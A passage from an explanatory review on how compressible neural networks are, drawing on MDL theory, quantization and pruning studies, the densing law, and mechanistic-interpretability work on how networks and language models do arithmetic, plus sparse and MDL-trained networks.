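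In a regular model, this comes to ½ log₂ n bits per parameter, as in classical MDL. With a million examples, each unit of λ takes about 20 bits, so the unused neuron takes about 10 bits. The same number of weights in a regular model would take nearly 10,000 bits.

Urdshals and colleagues prove that a two-part code with this length exists. Compared with a code based on the true distribution, its extra length is

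R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true distribution. Real text meets neither condition exactly, so experiments are needed to determine whether λ predicts how much a language model can be compressed.

### Does the coefficient predict compression?

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using copies saved at different points in training. They rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. If an allowed loss increase of ε corresponds to b bits per weight, their informal argument predicts

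b ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

They can't calculate λ for a large network, so they estimated it. They made small random changes to the weights, with a pull towards the trained values to keep them close, and measured the average rise in loss. A small rise means that many nearby settings work, so the estimate is low.

As the estimated coefficient rose, the models needed finer rounding. Over long stretches of training, straight lines fitted this relationship with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. Urdshals and colleagues left some of the saved copies out of these fits. They also describe the fitted quantity both as the number of values and as bits, though their formula predicts a straight line only for bits, the logarithm of the number of values.

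This is encouraging evidence for the theory, but weaker than the R² suggests, because both quantities generally increased during training, and any two quantities that rise smoothly together will be closely correlated. A harder test would compare models that had trained for the same time but had different coefficients. The permitted increase in loss was also large. If loss is measured in nats, as is usual, an increase of 0.5 means that the model gives the correct token about 40% less probability on a typical prediction.

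Other forms of compression gave weaker support. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher coefficients generally tolerated less compression, but the relationship levelled off late in the training of the largest model. They also removed attention heads (units that move information between tokens) at random and briefly retrained the models, but the results were too irregular to compare with the coefficient.

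The estimates may be biased because they depend on the sampling settings and because neural networks don't meet all the conditions that would guarantee a correct answer. So the coefficient gives a principled reason to expect λ below d/2, but these experiments don't reliably count the bits in a Pythia model.

They do suggest that training makes a network harder to compress. That seems to contradict *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which argues that networks are compressible because training gives their weights more structure. The paper estimates the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights in a sample of 200 vision models before and after training, and reports a reduction.

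Urdshals and colleagues measured how precisely we must state the weights to keep the loss low. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues instead estimated how much the weights repeat the same patterns. Their estimate divides the weights into small blocks, and repeated blocks add little to the total, so random starting weights look complex. But a computer normally generates those weights from a short seed, so a short program can reproduce them exactly. The starting weights therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity by the strict definition, even though the estimate is high, because the estimate captures only local patterns.

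Their method for building in repetition doesn't depend on that comparison. Mosaic-of-Motifs divides n weights into m blocks of s weights each and requires every block to be a copy of one of k patterns, or motifs. With q bits per weight, the description takes at most

k × s × q + m × ⌈log₂ k⌉ bits

plus a constant for the program that puts the blocks together. The first term describes the motifs and the second says which motif goes where. For example, a million 16-bit weights take 16 million bits when written out. With blocks of four weights and 256 motifs, the motifs take about 16,000 bits and their arrangement takes 2 million, so the total is about an eighth of the original.

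Bakhtiarifard and colleagues report that networks trained under this restriction lost little or no performance. Fewer than 1% of the weights were zero, so the saving came from repetition rather than deleted connections. A network's long list of non-zero weights can therefore have a much shorter description.

### What compression loses

In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues found that a pruned image classifier could have nearly the same overall accuracy as the original but do much worse on a small set of images, many of them unusual or hard to classify. The long-tail theory of memorisation would predict this, since rare cases contribute little to average accuracy.

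For language models, von Rad and colleagues describe a different pattern, which they call knowledge bias. They argue that compressed models keep most of their factual knowledge but lose much more of their ability to reason, work in other languages and follow instructions. When they pruned half of Llama 3.1 8B with a method called Wanda, the model kept 84% of its knowledge score and 40% of its reasoning score.

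Part of that gap comes from the scoring. Guessing earns 25% on a four-option exam but almost nothing on GSM8K, where the model has to produce the answer. A stricter version of Wanda, which deletes two of every four neighbouring weights, reduced the MMLU score to 27.6, barely better than guessing, but the model's knowledge retention across all the multiple-choice tests was 61%.

We can correct for this by subtracting 25 points from the multiple-choice scores before and after compression. The next table shows what share of the original model's adjusted score each compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B kept.

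| Method | MMLU | Global-MMLU-Lite | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning (Wanda) | 43% | 51% | 25% |
| Pruning (SparseGPT) | 64% | 69% | 48% |
| 4-bit weights (AWQ) | 100% | 94% | 95% |
| 4-bit weights (GPTQ) | 100% | 78% | 93% |
| Distillation (Minitron-Width) | 91% | 57% | 67% |
| Distillation (Minitron-Depth) | 99% | 57% | 39% |

Reasoning suffers more than knowledge, but pruning also damages knowledge badly. Whether other languages suffer more than English depends on the compression method. Distillation and GPTQ lowered scores much more on the 14-language test than on the English one, but pruning did not. On Qwen 2.5 7B, these differences between languages were small. The 14-language score is an average, so it could hide larger losses in the rarest languages.

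Reasoning may be fragile because it takes many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 20-step solution without error 82% of the time. If compression lowers per-step accuracy to 95%, the model succeeds only 36% of the time. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small quantization errors accumulate this way. A large fall in a reasoning score therefore doesn't mean that compression has removed many reasoning skills.

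MMLU mostly tests established academic subjects, so a good score after compression doesn't show that rare facts survived. There is reason to doubt that they did, because rounding to four bits reduced the models' capacity for facts by about two thirds in Allen-Zhu and Li's storage experiments. Released models may lose less, since methods such as AWQ round more carefully and the models may not be storing as many facts as they can. But questions about common facts would be a poor way to detect a loss, because those facts appear so often in training that a model may store them more robustly.

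Safety needs separate tests as well. Von Rad and colleagues used 30 datasets to test truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics, and found that a compressed model could keep its ordinary performance but lose safety, fairness or privacy. Someone who tests only knowledge and reasoning could therefore release a compressed model without noticing a change in how it handles dangerous requests.

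Pruning methods use sample text to decide which weights matter, so some of the damage comes from the choice of text rather than from having too few weights left. When von Rad and colleagues chose text suited to reasoning, pruned models' reasoning performance improved by up to 50% in relative terms. Further training after pruning can also restore performance. But Chen, Hu and colleagues found in *P2 Law* that, for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, adding more data to this training brought only limited gains once the dataset was large.

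### Do small new models show that old ones were wasteful?

Researchers can also get a smaller model by training a new one. In February 2024, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched or beat Mistral 7B, which had come out four months earlier and was nearly three times the size. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is part of a regular trend.

They define a model's capability density as

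ρ = N̂ / N

where N is its actual number of parameters and N̂ is the number that a reference model would need to get the same score. If a model with 4 billion parameters performs like a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3. Xiao and colleagues calculated densities for 29 open models from their results on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. The published version covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

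Density doesn't measure how tightly a model packs information, because the reference models have a fixed training set of one trillion tokens. Xiao and colleagues describe the reference loss as

loss = a × N^−α + b × D^−β

where D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. More data reduces the second term. But when they calculate N̂, they hold D fixed and treat the whole improvement as if it came from extra parameters. A model identical to a reference model but trained on ten times the data would therefore have a density above 1, even though it has the same number of weights.

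Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the increase in density to more and better data. The first Llama models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and had densities below 0.1, while Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens that its developers had carefully cleaned. Some of the increase may not be real, because test questions, or material very like them, can get into the training data and inflate the figures, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge.

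The trend also doesn't seem to hold for rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compares 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on questions about obscure people, places and institutions. A tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points. At a fixed size, models improved by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If density for these facts had doubled every 3.5 months, the gain would have been 1.29 points a month. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models of a fixed size improved by about 2 points a month.

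That is good evidence against a 3.5-month doubling time for rare facts. But the paper's claim that factual capacity does not compress goes further than the data, because the range of uncertainty extends to 0.33 points a month, which would mean a doubling time of about 14 months. The densing law also describes the best model available at each date, while this analysis estimates the average trend.

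Two features of the test may hide improvement. The test excludes questions that a smaller model in a chosen series got right and a larger one got wrong, which makes accuracy follow size more closely. It also gives no credit for declining to answer, so a newer model that declines more often can score lower even if it stores no fewer facts.

These results are compatible with knowledge bias, although they look like its reverse. New small models reason better than old ones of the same size but recall few additional rare facts, while compressed models lose more reasoning than knowledge. Retraining can produce a better procedure that fits in fewer weights, whereas pruning damages the existing one. The questions also differ, since the MMLU facts that survive compression are much better known than those in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.

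If a small new model matches a large old one on a test, the test doesn't require the larger number of parameters, but the old model may not contain a smaller one that we could extract. If most of the old weights were unnecessary, compression should produce denser models, meaning models with more capability per parameter. In four of the five cases that Xiao and colleagues examined, including three smaller models derived from Llama 3.1 8B, the compressed model was less dense than its original. They suggest that the compressed models hadn't trained enough after compression, so better methods may change this.

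Better training is therefore the more likely explanation for why small new models can match larger old ones on reasoning and similar skills. The old models wasted capacity in the sense that the same number of weights could have supported better performance with more and cleaner data. But deleting some of those weights could not recover the missing performance, because they never contained it. A small new model that matches an old one on reasoning may still have less room to store rare facts.

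## Does training leave a few general mechanisms or many special cases?

Compression tests show how much of a network we can discard, but not what kind of mechanism is left. A model that adds two numbers correctly might contain a general procedure, a table of sums, or many partial rules that usually agree on the right answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to distinguish these possibilities by working out a network's algorithm from its weights and activations. Arithmetic suits this work because we already know what the general procedure and the full table look like.

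### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the clearest example of a compact mechanism in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network had about 226,000 weights and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. A table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits, so the network had room to store one even at 2 bits per weight.

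The network learned to treat numbers as angles instead. If we space the numbers evenly around a circle, adding them means adding their angles, and going past 112 leads back to 0. The first layer converts each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The middle of the network then combines the two inputs using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

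sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, each possible answer c gets the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly, because the right answer scores 1 and some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 16 away from the right one. They nearly match its score at three of the frequencies but not at the other two.

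Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula that used only one frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and didn't change the accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output severely hurt performance. Removing everything else from the output reduced the already tiny loss by 70%, so the rest of what the network computed was slightly harmful.

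### From memorising to generalising

The network didn't start with this algorithm. It soon got all the training pairs right, but for about 10,000 passes through the data it did badly on the other pairs. Then its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues tracked the change with two extra measurements. They calculated the loss using only the five frequencies, to see how well the circular algorithm worked by itself. They also calculated the training loss without those frequencies, to see how well the network could do using memorised answers.

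| Phase | Passes through the data | Test loss | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The general mechanism was therefore in place well before the test scores rose, so a sudden jump in a test score need not mean that a network has suddenly learned something. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised answers as noise that hampered the general algorithm until the cleanup.

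Both solutions fit the training data, but the circular one uses smaller weights, and weight decay penalises large weights. Networks trained without weight decay or some other regularisation didn't grok. With enough training data the delay disappeared, and the training and test losses fell together. We would expect something similar from MDL, because a table gets longer with each new example while a rule stays the same length. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also explains grokking as a contest between an efficient general circuit and a less efficient memorising one, and hypothesises that no other kind of circuit matters for the loss in modular addition.

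### Do all networks find the same algorithm?

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that transformers trained on this task don't all learn the same algorithm. Depending on the training settings, a transformer might use the algorithm above, which they named the clock, or a different one that they named the pizza. Some networks used both at once. An explanation of one network may therefore not carry over to another.

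A pizza network averages the two inputs' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. If the inputs are at 80 and 100 degrees, their midpoint lies in the 90-degree direction, which is half the sum, and the network can compute the answer from that. If they are at 0 and 170 degrees, the midpoint is so close to the centre that its direction is hard to determine, and the network has to use other frequencies for that pair.

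McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two algorithms are versions of the same algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. This doesn't work directly for 113, which is prime, but a network can do something close to it.

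At frequency 14, numbers that are 8 apart land at almost the same point on the circle, because 8 × 14 is one less than 113. A neuron at that frequency might respond when the answer is 50, 58, 66 or 74 but not when it is 54, which is on the opposite side. At frequency 35, 50 and 58 are nearly opposite each other, so a neuron at that frequency can respond to one and not the other. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and combining a few groupings leaves only one answer. McCracken and colleagues call these groups approximate cosets.

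They tested the idea on networks with one to four layers and many moduli. In networks without attention, they could replace every neuron's input with simple sine waves and keep 100% accuracy. Transformers needed a more complicated mixture of waves after the first layer. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicted.

In one large exception, networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable representation of the input numbers learned every available frequency, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113. Adding a layer or a trainable representation cut this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. Two networks can therefore follow the same general scheme even when one uses about ten times as many frequencies as the other.

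Whether these networks share an algorithm depends on how detailed a description we want. The general scheme fits both clocks and pizzas, but we can't use it to predict that a pizza network will do poorly on inputs on opposite sides of the circle. The scheme is also less certain beyond modular addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed that networks use one method both for modular addition and for combining permutations, but Dashiell Stander and colleagues trained networks on permutations under the same conditions and found a different mechanism, based on exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues argue that their scheme covers this mechanism too, and conjecture that it extends to other groups.

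The trigonometric method also appears outside transformers and simple layered networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in a diffusion model (a network that generates images by removing noise) trained to do modular addition with pictures of numbers. The evidence still comes from the same small task, though.

### How language models add

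Models trained on ordinary text look much less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They ran a model on a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's activations with those from another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, the components that mattered accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it got right. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to get the answers right.

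Most of these neurons followed partial rules. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as an even first number. Each rule that applies to 226 − 68 can raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest-scoring answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules like these and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", something between an algorithm and a memorised table.

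They tested this idea by switching off neurons. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their rules applied to the problem, reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Switching off the same number at random reduced it much less. When Llama 3 8B got a problem wrong, it usually had plenty of relevant neurons, but they gave the right answer too little support.

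Pythia-6.9B also showed no sign of grokking. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of the model saved between step 23,000, when it first became good at arithmetic, and the end of training at step 143,000. The model built up its final set of rules gradually and relied on rules of this kind throughout, with no general procedure replacing them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, on sums of two numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number by its position along a line and around four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Together, the line and circles form a kind of helix that takes nine values to describe.

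To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it an addition problem with the wrong first number, then inserted activations rebuilt from the helix's nine values for the right number. At the most responsive layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21. Inserting the original activations, which contain 4,096 values, raised it by 8.34, and a standard nine-value summary raised it by 6.13. So the helix captures most of the information about a number that GPT-J uses when adding.

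Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation. Attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the end of the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They think the middle layers use the same trigonometric identities as Nanda's network, but they couldn't isolate that step. The evidence for a circular representation is therefore much better than the evidence that the model uses those identities to add.

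Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds 36 and 59. It used attribution graphs, which partly trace the steps from one prompt to the output, and tested the resulting hypotheses by altering the model's internal activity. Two pathways work in parallel. One estimates that the answer is roughly 92, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, which together give 95. This method is more compact than storing every sum, because a table of last digits has 100 entries, while a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 has 10,000.

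### Do the accounts conflict?

These papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Suppose a neuron computes cos(2π(s − 6)/10) − 0.5, where s is the sum, and outputs zero if the result is negative. It is active only when the last digit of s is 5, 6 or 7. Sorting neurons by the problems that activate them would yield a rule about last digits, while fitting waves would yield a period of 10, and both descriptions would be correct. The two pathways in Claude are also consistent with a helix, whose line and largest circle carry information about size and whose circle of 10 carries the last digit.

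Five frequencies describe nearly all of the useful computation in Nanda's network, and deleting everything else does not hurt its performance. Yet even this network looks like many separate rules if we examine one neuron at a time. On McCracken's account, each neuron responds to a group of possible answers, and the output layer adds up the neurons' contributions to each answer. Nobody has explained a language model's addition as completely as this network's.

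Kantamneni and Tegmark came closest with GPT-J. When they kept 1% of its neurons and replaced the rest with their average values, the model still solved 80% of the sums. When they also replaced the inputs to that 1% with fitted waves, the model performed about three quarters as well as it had with the real inputs. The missing quarter might come from other rules, or the waves might just fit poorly.

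The helix also did worse than the standard nine-value summary on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation. They accept that waves contribute but call them a partial view of arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the clock could be one of several methods a model uses at once.

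The evidence best fits a mixture of general mechanisms and special cases. GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B have a compact code for numbers that many problems share, but they combine the numbers using many neurons with partial and imperfect rules. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums below 100 right and Llama 3.1 8B got 98%, whereas a clean algorithm would make no mistakes. The results may not carry over to models that read one digit at a time, which need another way to put the digits together. They also don't describe how a model adds when it can write out its working.

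### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suggest that this kind of untidiness is a general fault of ordinary training. They call this the "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing someone's hair colour in a picture also changes the leaves behind them.

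Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. A small network drew each image by taking the position of each pixel and returning its colour. The image therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, and we can display each neuron's output as an image too.

One of these evolved networks produces an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights and using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull, and the two images look identical.

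The networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network computes a patchwork of irregular patterns and becomes symmetric only at the output, after 12 layers. Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the mouth or made an eye wink, and most changes left a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changing any of the weights they varied produced meaningless distortion.

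Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network has an orderly structure that can't be seen in single neurons. The disorder remained when they viewed the network's activations along other directions and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. They found the same contrast with two other pictures, and the disorder also appeared when they used the standard type of neuron.

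This is good evidence that very different mechanisms can produce identical outputs. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues in causal terms that two representations can agree on all the observed data and still respond differently to an intervention. The skulls are also hard to reconcile with a strong version of simplicity bias, because describing half of a nearly symmetric picture and mirroring it should take fewer bits than describing both halves separately.

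But the comparison favours the evolved network. Picbreeder makes new pictures by altering networks at random, and people keep the ones they like. A network whose pictures survive small changes is therefore more likely to have interesting descendants, and the weight test measures how well pictures survive such changes. The other network was trained only to match one picture, with no reward for being easy to vary. Kumar and colleagues also chose the skull as a prime example of a well-organised network, so it isn't a typical product of evolution.

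It is also unclear which difference between the methods matters. Picbreeder's networks start small and grow, people guide the search, and there is no fixed target. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything resembling a skull did. In 2011 Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley gave the same evolutionary algorithm Picbreeder images as fixed targets to reproduce, and the resulting networks were larger than the originals. This suggests that aiming directly at a target causes more of the problem than gradient descent does.

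Kumar and colleagues offer weaker evidence from large models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three. They take this as clear evidence that the model uses different procedures for different objects. But a single procedure could make the same mistake if it received a distorted version of the second question, so we can't tell from the answers alone. GPT-4 gets both right, which could mean that it has one general procedure or more special cases.

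They also cite the bag of heuristics, Claude's addition and a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, which tracks the board using many local rules about particular squares. These examples show that networks often use special cases where a general rule exists, but not that the special cases are disconnected. The shared helix suggests that some are connected. Kumar and colleagues think superposition is probably a consequence of fracture and entanglement, but in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, superposition was an orderly way to save space.

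### Is the disorder useful?

A network can depend on a messy mechanism even when the task doesn't require one. Ablation can show only that the network depends on it. Removing Pythia's heuristic neurons ruins its arithmetic, so the model relies on them, but addition doesn't require them, since a pocket calculator adds without them. Changing almost any weight in the trained skull network spoils the picture, yet the evolved network draws the same picture in a more orderly way. In Nanda's network, the memorised answers fitted the training data early on but became a hindrance once the general circuit had formed.

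To show that a task doesn't require a disordered network, we need to find a tidier one that does the same job. Researchers have found such networks for modular addition and the skull image, partly because these tasks have short rules or strong symmetries. Unrelated facts such as birthdays have neither, so we can't infer from arithmetic that most of the complexity in a language model is unnecessary.

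A tidy mechanism may still have advantages that ordinary tests don't measure. Kumar and colleagues argue that it should help a model learn new things, produce variations on what it has learned and handle subjects with little data. They also distinguish tidiness from compression, because the shortest description of one skull image might have no separate control for the mouth. More data might produce the tidier mechanism, as it did in modular addition, or might only add more special cases that together give better answers. Kumar and colleagues propose training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight and eventually far more, to see whether symmetry appears in its internal representation.

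## What does it cost to train a network to be simple?

Ordinary training scores a network only on its outputs, so nothing pushed the network trained to draw the skull toward an orderly internal structure. Researchers can add that pressure by limiting complexity during training, but they have to choose which kind to limit. Limiting the number of connections, for example, has different drawbacks from limiting the number of bits.

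### Transformers with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while keeping most of their weights at zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the number they kept, usually over the first half of training, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A zero weight could return if a later step made it large enough. This method makes the network learn a solution that needs few connections, whereas pruning after training deletes connections the network already relies on.

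The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for each choice, they gave every node (a neuron or one of the channels that carry information between layers) an on-off switch. They trained the switches to keep as few nodes on as possible while the model still gave the right continuation a probability of about 86% on a typical example. Nodes that were off stayed at their average activation instead of responding to the input.

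The circuits that Gao and colleagues found in a model with a limit on its nonzero weights were about 16 times smaller than those the same procedure found in a dense model, which has no such limit. The two models predicted code equally well. The model could still do the task when they froze everything outside a circuit, but did it badly when they froze only the circuit.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in an early layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies its type to the end of the string.

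Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list with one bracket, as if it were flat. Gao and colleagues tested long lists, and the full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Because the circuit predicted this unexpected error, it is more convincing than if it had only accounted for correct answers.

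Researchers chose three simple-looking circuits to study by hand, and each took a researcher about a day. On more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

Larger networks had a better trade-off between ability and simplicity. At a fixed total size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. The wider network has more places to put each connection, and each neuron has fewer connections.

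The larger network is more complex by description length, however. Suppose a million weights are nonzero. Recording their positions takes about 4.7 million bits if they make up 1 in 10 of all weights, but 11.4 million if they make up 1 in 1,000. As the network grows, its circuits become easier to explain, but the whole network takes more bits to write down. Training on more data improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

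The main drawback is computation. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Weights set to zero save little time on current hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its other units, which handle scattered weights better. Training also computes an update for every weight, including the zeros, to determine which zeros should become nonzero again.

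Gao and colleagues conclude that they can't use this method to train an interpretable frontier model. They had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the same limit.

A sparse model might still help explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect, and they describe this work as preliminary.

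Later work supports the claim that sparse models are easier to read, but raises doubts about the circuits extracted from them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that researchers can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues but argues that their extraction method can find circuits that the original model didn't use. Parts of a circuit can change function once the rest of the model is frozen, and the circuit can behave very differently from the model on inputs slightly different from those used to find it. The 16-fold reduction therefore measures how small a working circuit can be, and the mechanism that the whole model uses may be larger.

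### Training on description length

Limiting the number of nonzero weights doesn't limit how much information each one holds. The one-parameter sine rule can fit any pattern of labels if its parameter has enough digits. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by training networks to minimize the full two-part code, which counts the bits for both the network and the data.

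Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry information forward in their activations. One code for describing them lists each neuron, its type and its connections, and writes each weight as a fraction. The weight 1/10 takes about 12 bits. Changing it slightly, to 0.1001, makes the fraction 1,001/10,000, which takes about 51 bits. Because the length jumps like this, gradient descent has no slope to follow.

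Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks, such as adding a neuron or altering a weight, and favours the networks with the shortest total description. They ran it on a population of 125,000 networks for 25,000 generations.

In one task, the networks read strings of a's followed by the same number of b's and had to predict each next symbol. After training on 500 strings with at most 22 a's, the chosen network correctly predicted every symbol that the rule determines in strings with 23 to 1,023 a's. It has a counter that goes up by one for each a and down by one for each b, and it is small enough that Lan and colleagues could prove it works for strings of any length.

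The best of 84 standard configurations scored 99.8%, but a network could get that score by correctly predicting every b after the first and missing the end of every string, because the test strings contain more than 500 b's on average. The standard network also needed 0.51 bits per symbol, about twice the optimum of 0.26 that the MDL network reached.

The method also found an algorithm for addition. The network reads two binary numbers from right to left, and at each step it adds the two digits and the carry. It halves this sum and rounds down to get the next carry, then subtracts twice that carry from the sum to get the digit of the answer. If both digits and the carry are 1, the sum is 3, so the next carry and the answer's digit are both 1. Lan and colleagues trained the network on all pairs of numbers up to 20 and proved that it can add any two numbers. On a test with larger numbers, the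 best standard network scored 79.4%.

These comparisons favour the MDL networks somewhat. They could use a neuron that rounds down, which is very convenient for addition and which the standard networks didn't have. They also had a far larger search. Even so, the search didn't always succeed. To check that two kinds of brackets match, a network has to remember the order in which they opened. Lan and colleagues built a network by hand that could do this, with a total description of 147,804 bits. That was shorter, and so better by the MDL measure, than the best network their search found, which took 148,497 bits.

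In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) separated the objective from the search by starting with networks that were already correct and testing whether further training would keep the correct solution. They compared MDL with two standard penalties: L1, which adds up the sizes of the weights, and L2, which adds up their squares. The table shows how far the final network's test loss was above the optimum when the genetic algorithm could change both structure and weights.

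| Task | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Addition formulas | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Simplified English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

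(The test sets leave out very long strings, so a network can score slightly better than the optimum.)

L1 and L2 move a network away from a perfect solution because they measure the size of its weights rather than its complexity. The network that matches a's and b's uses the number −15 to keep one of its outputs very small. In Lan and colleagues' encoding, −15 and 1/10 each take about 12 bits, but the L2 penalty for −15 is 22,500 times as large. Musat's theorem, which connects small weights to short programs, doesn't apply to these networks because it requires weights of fixed precision.

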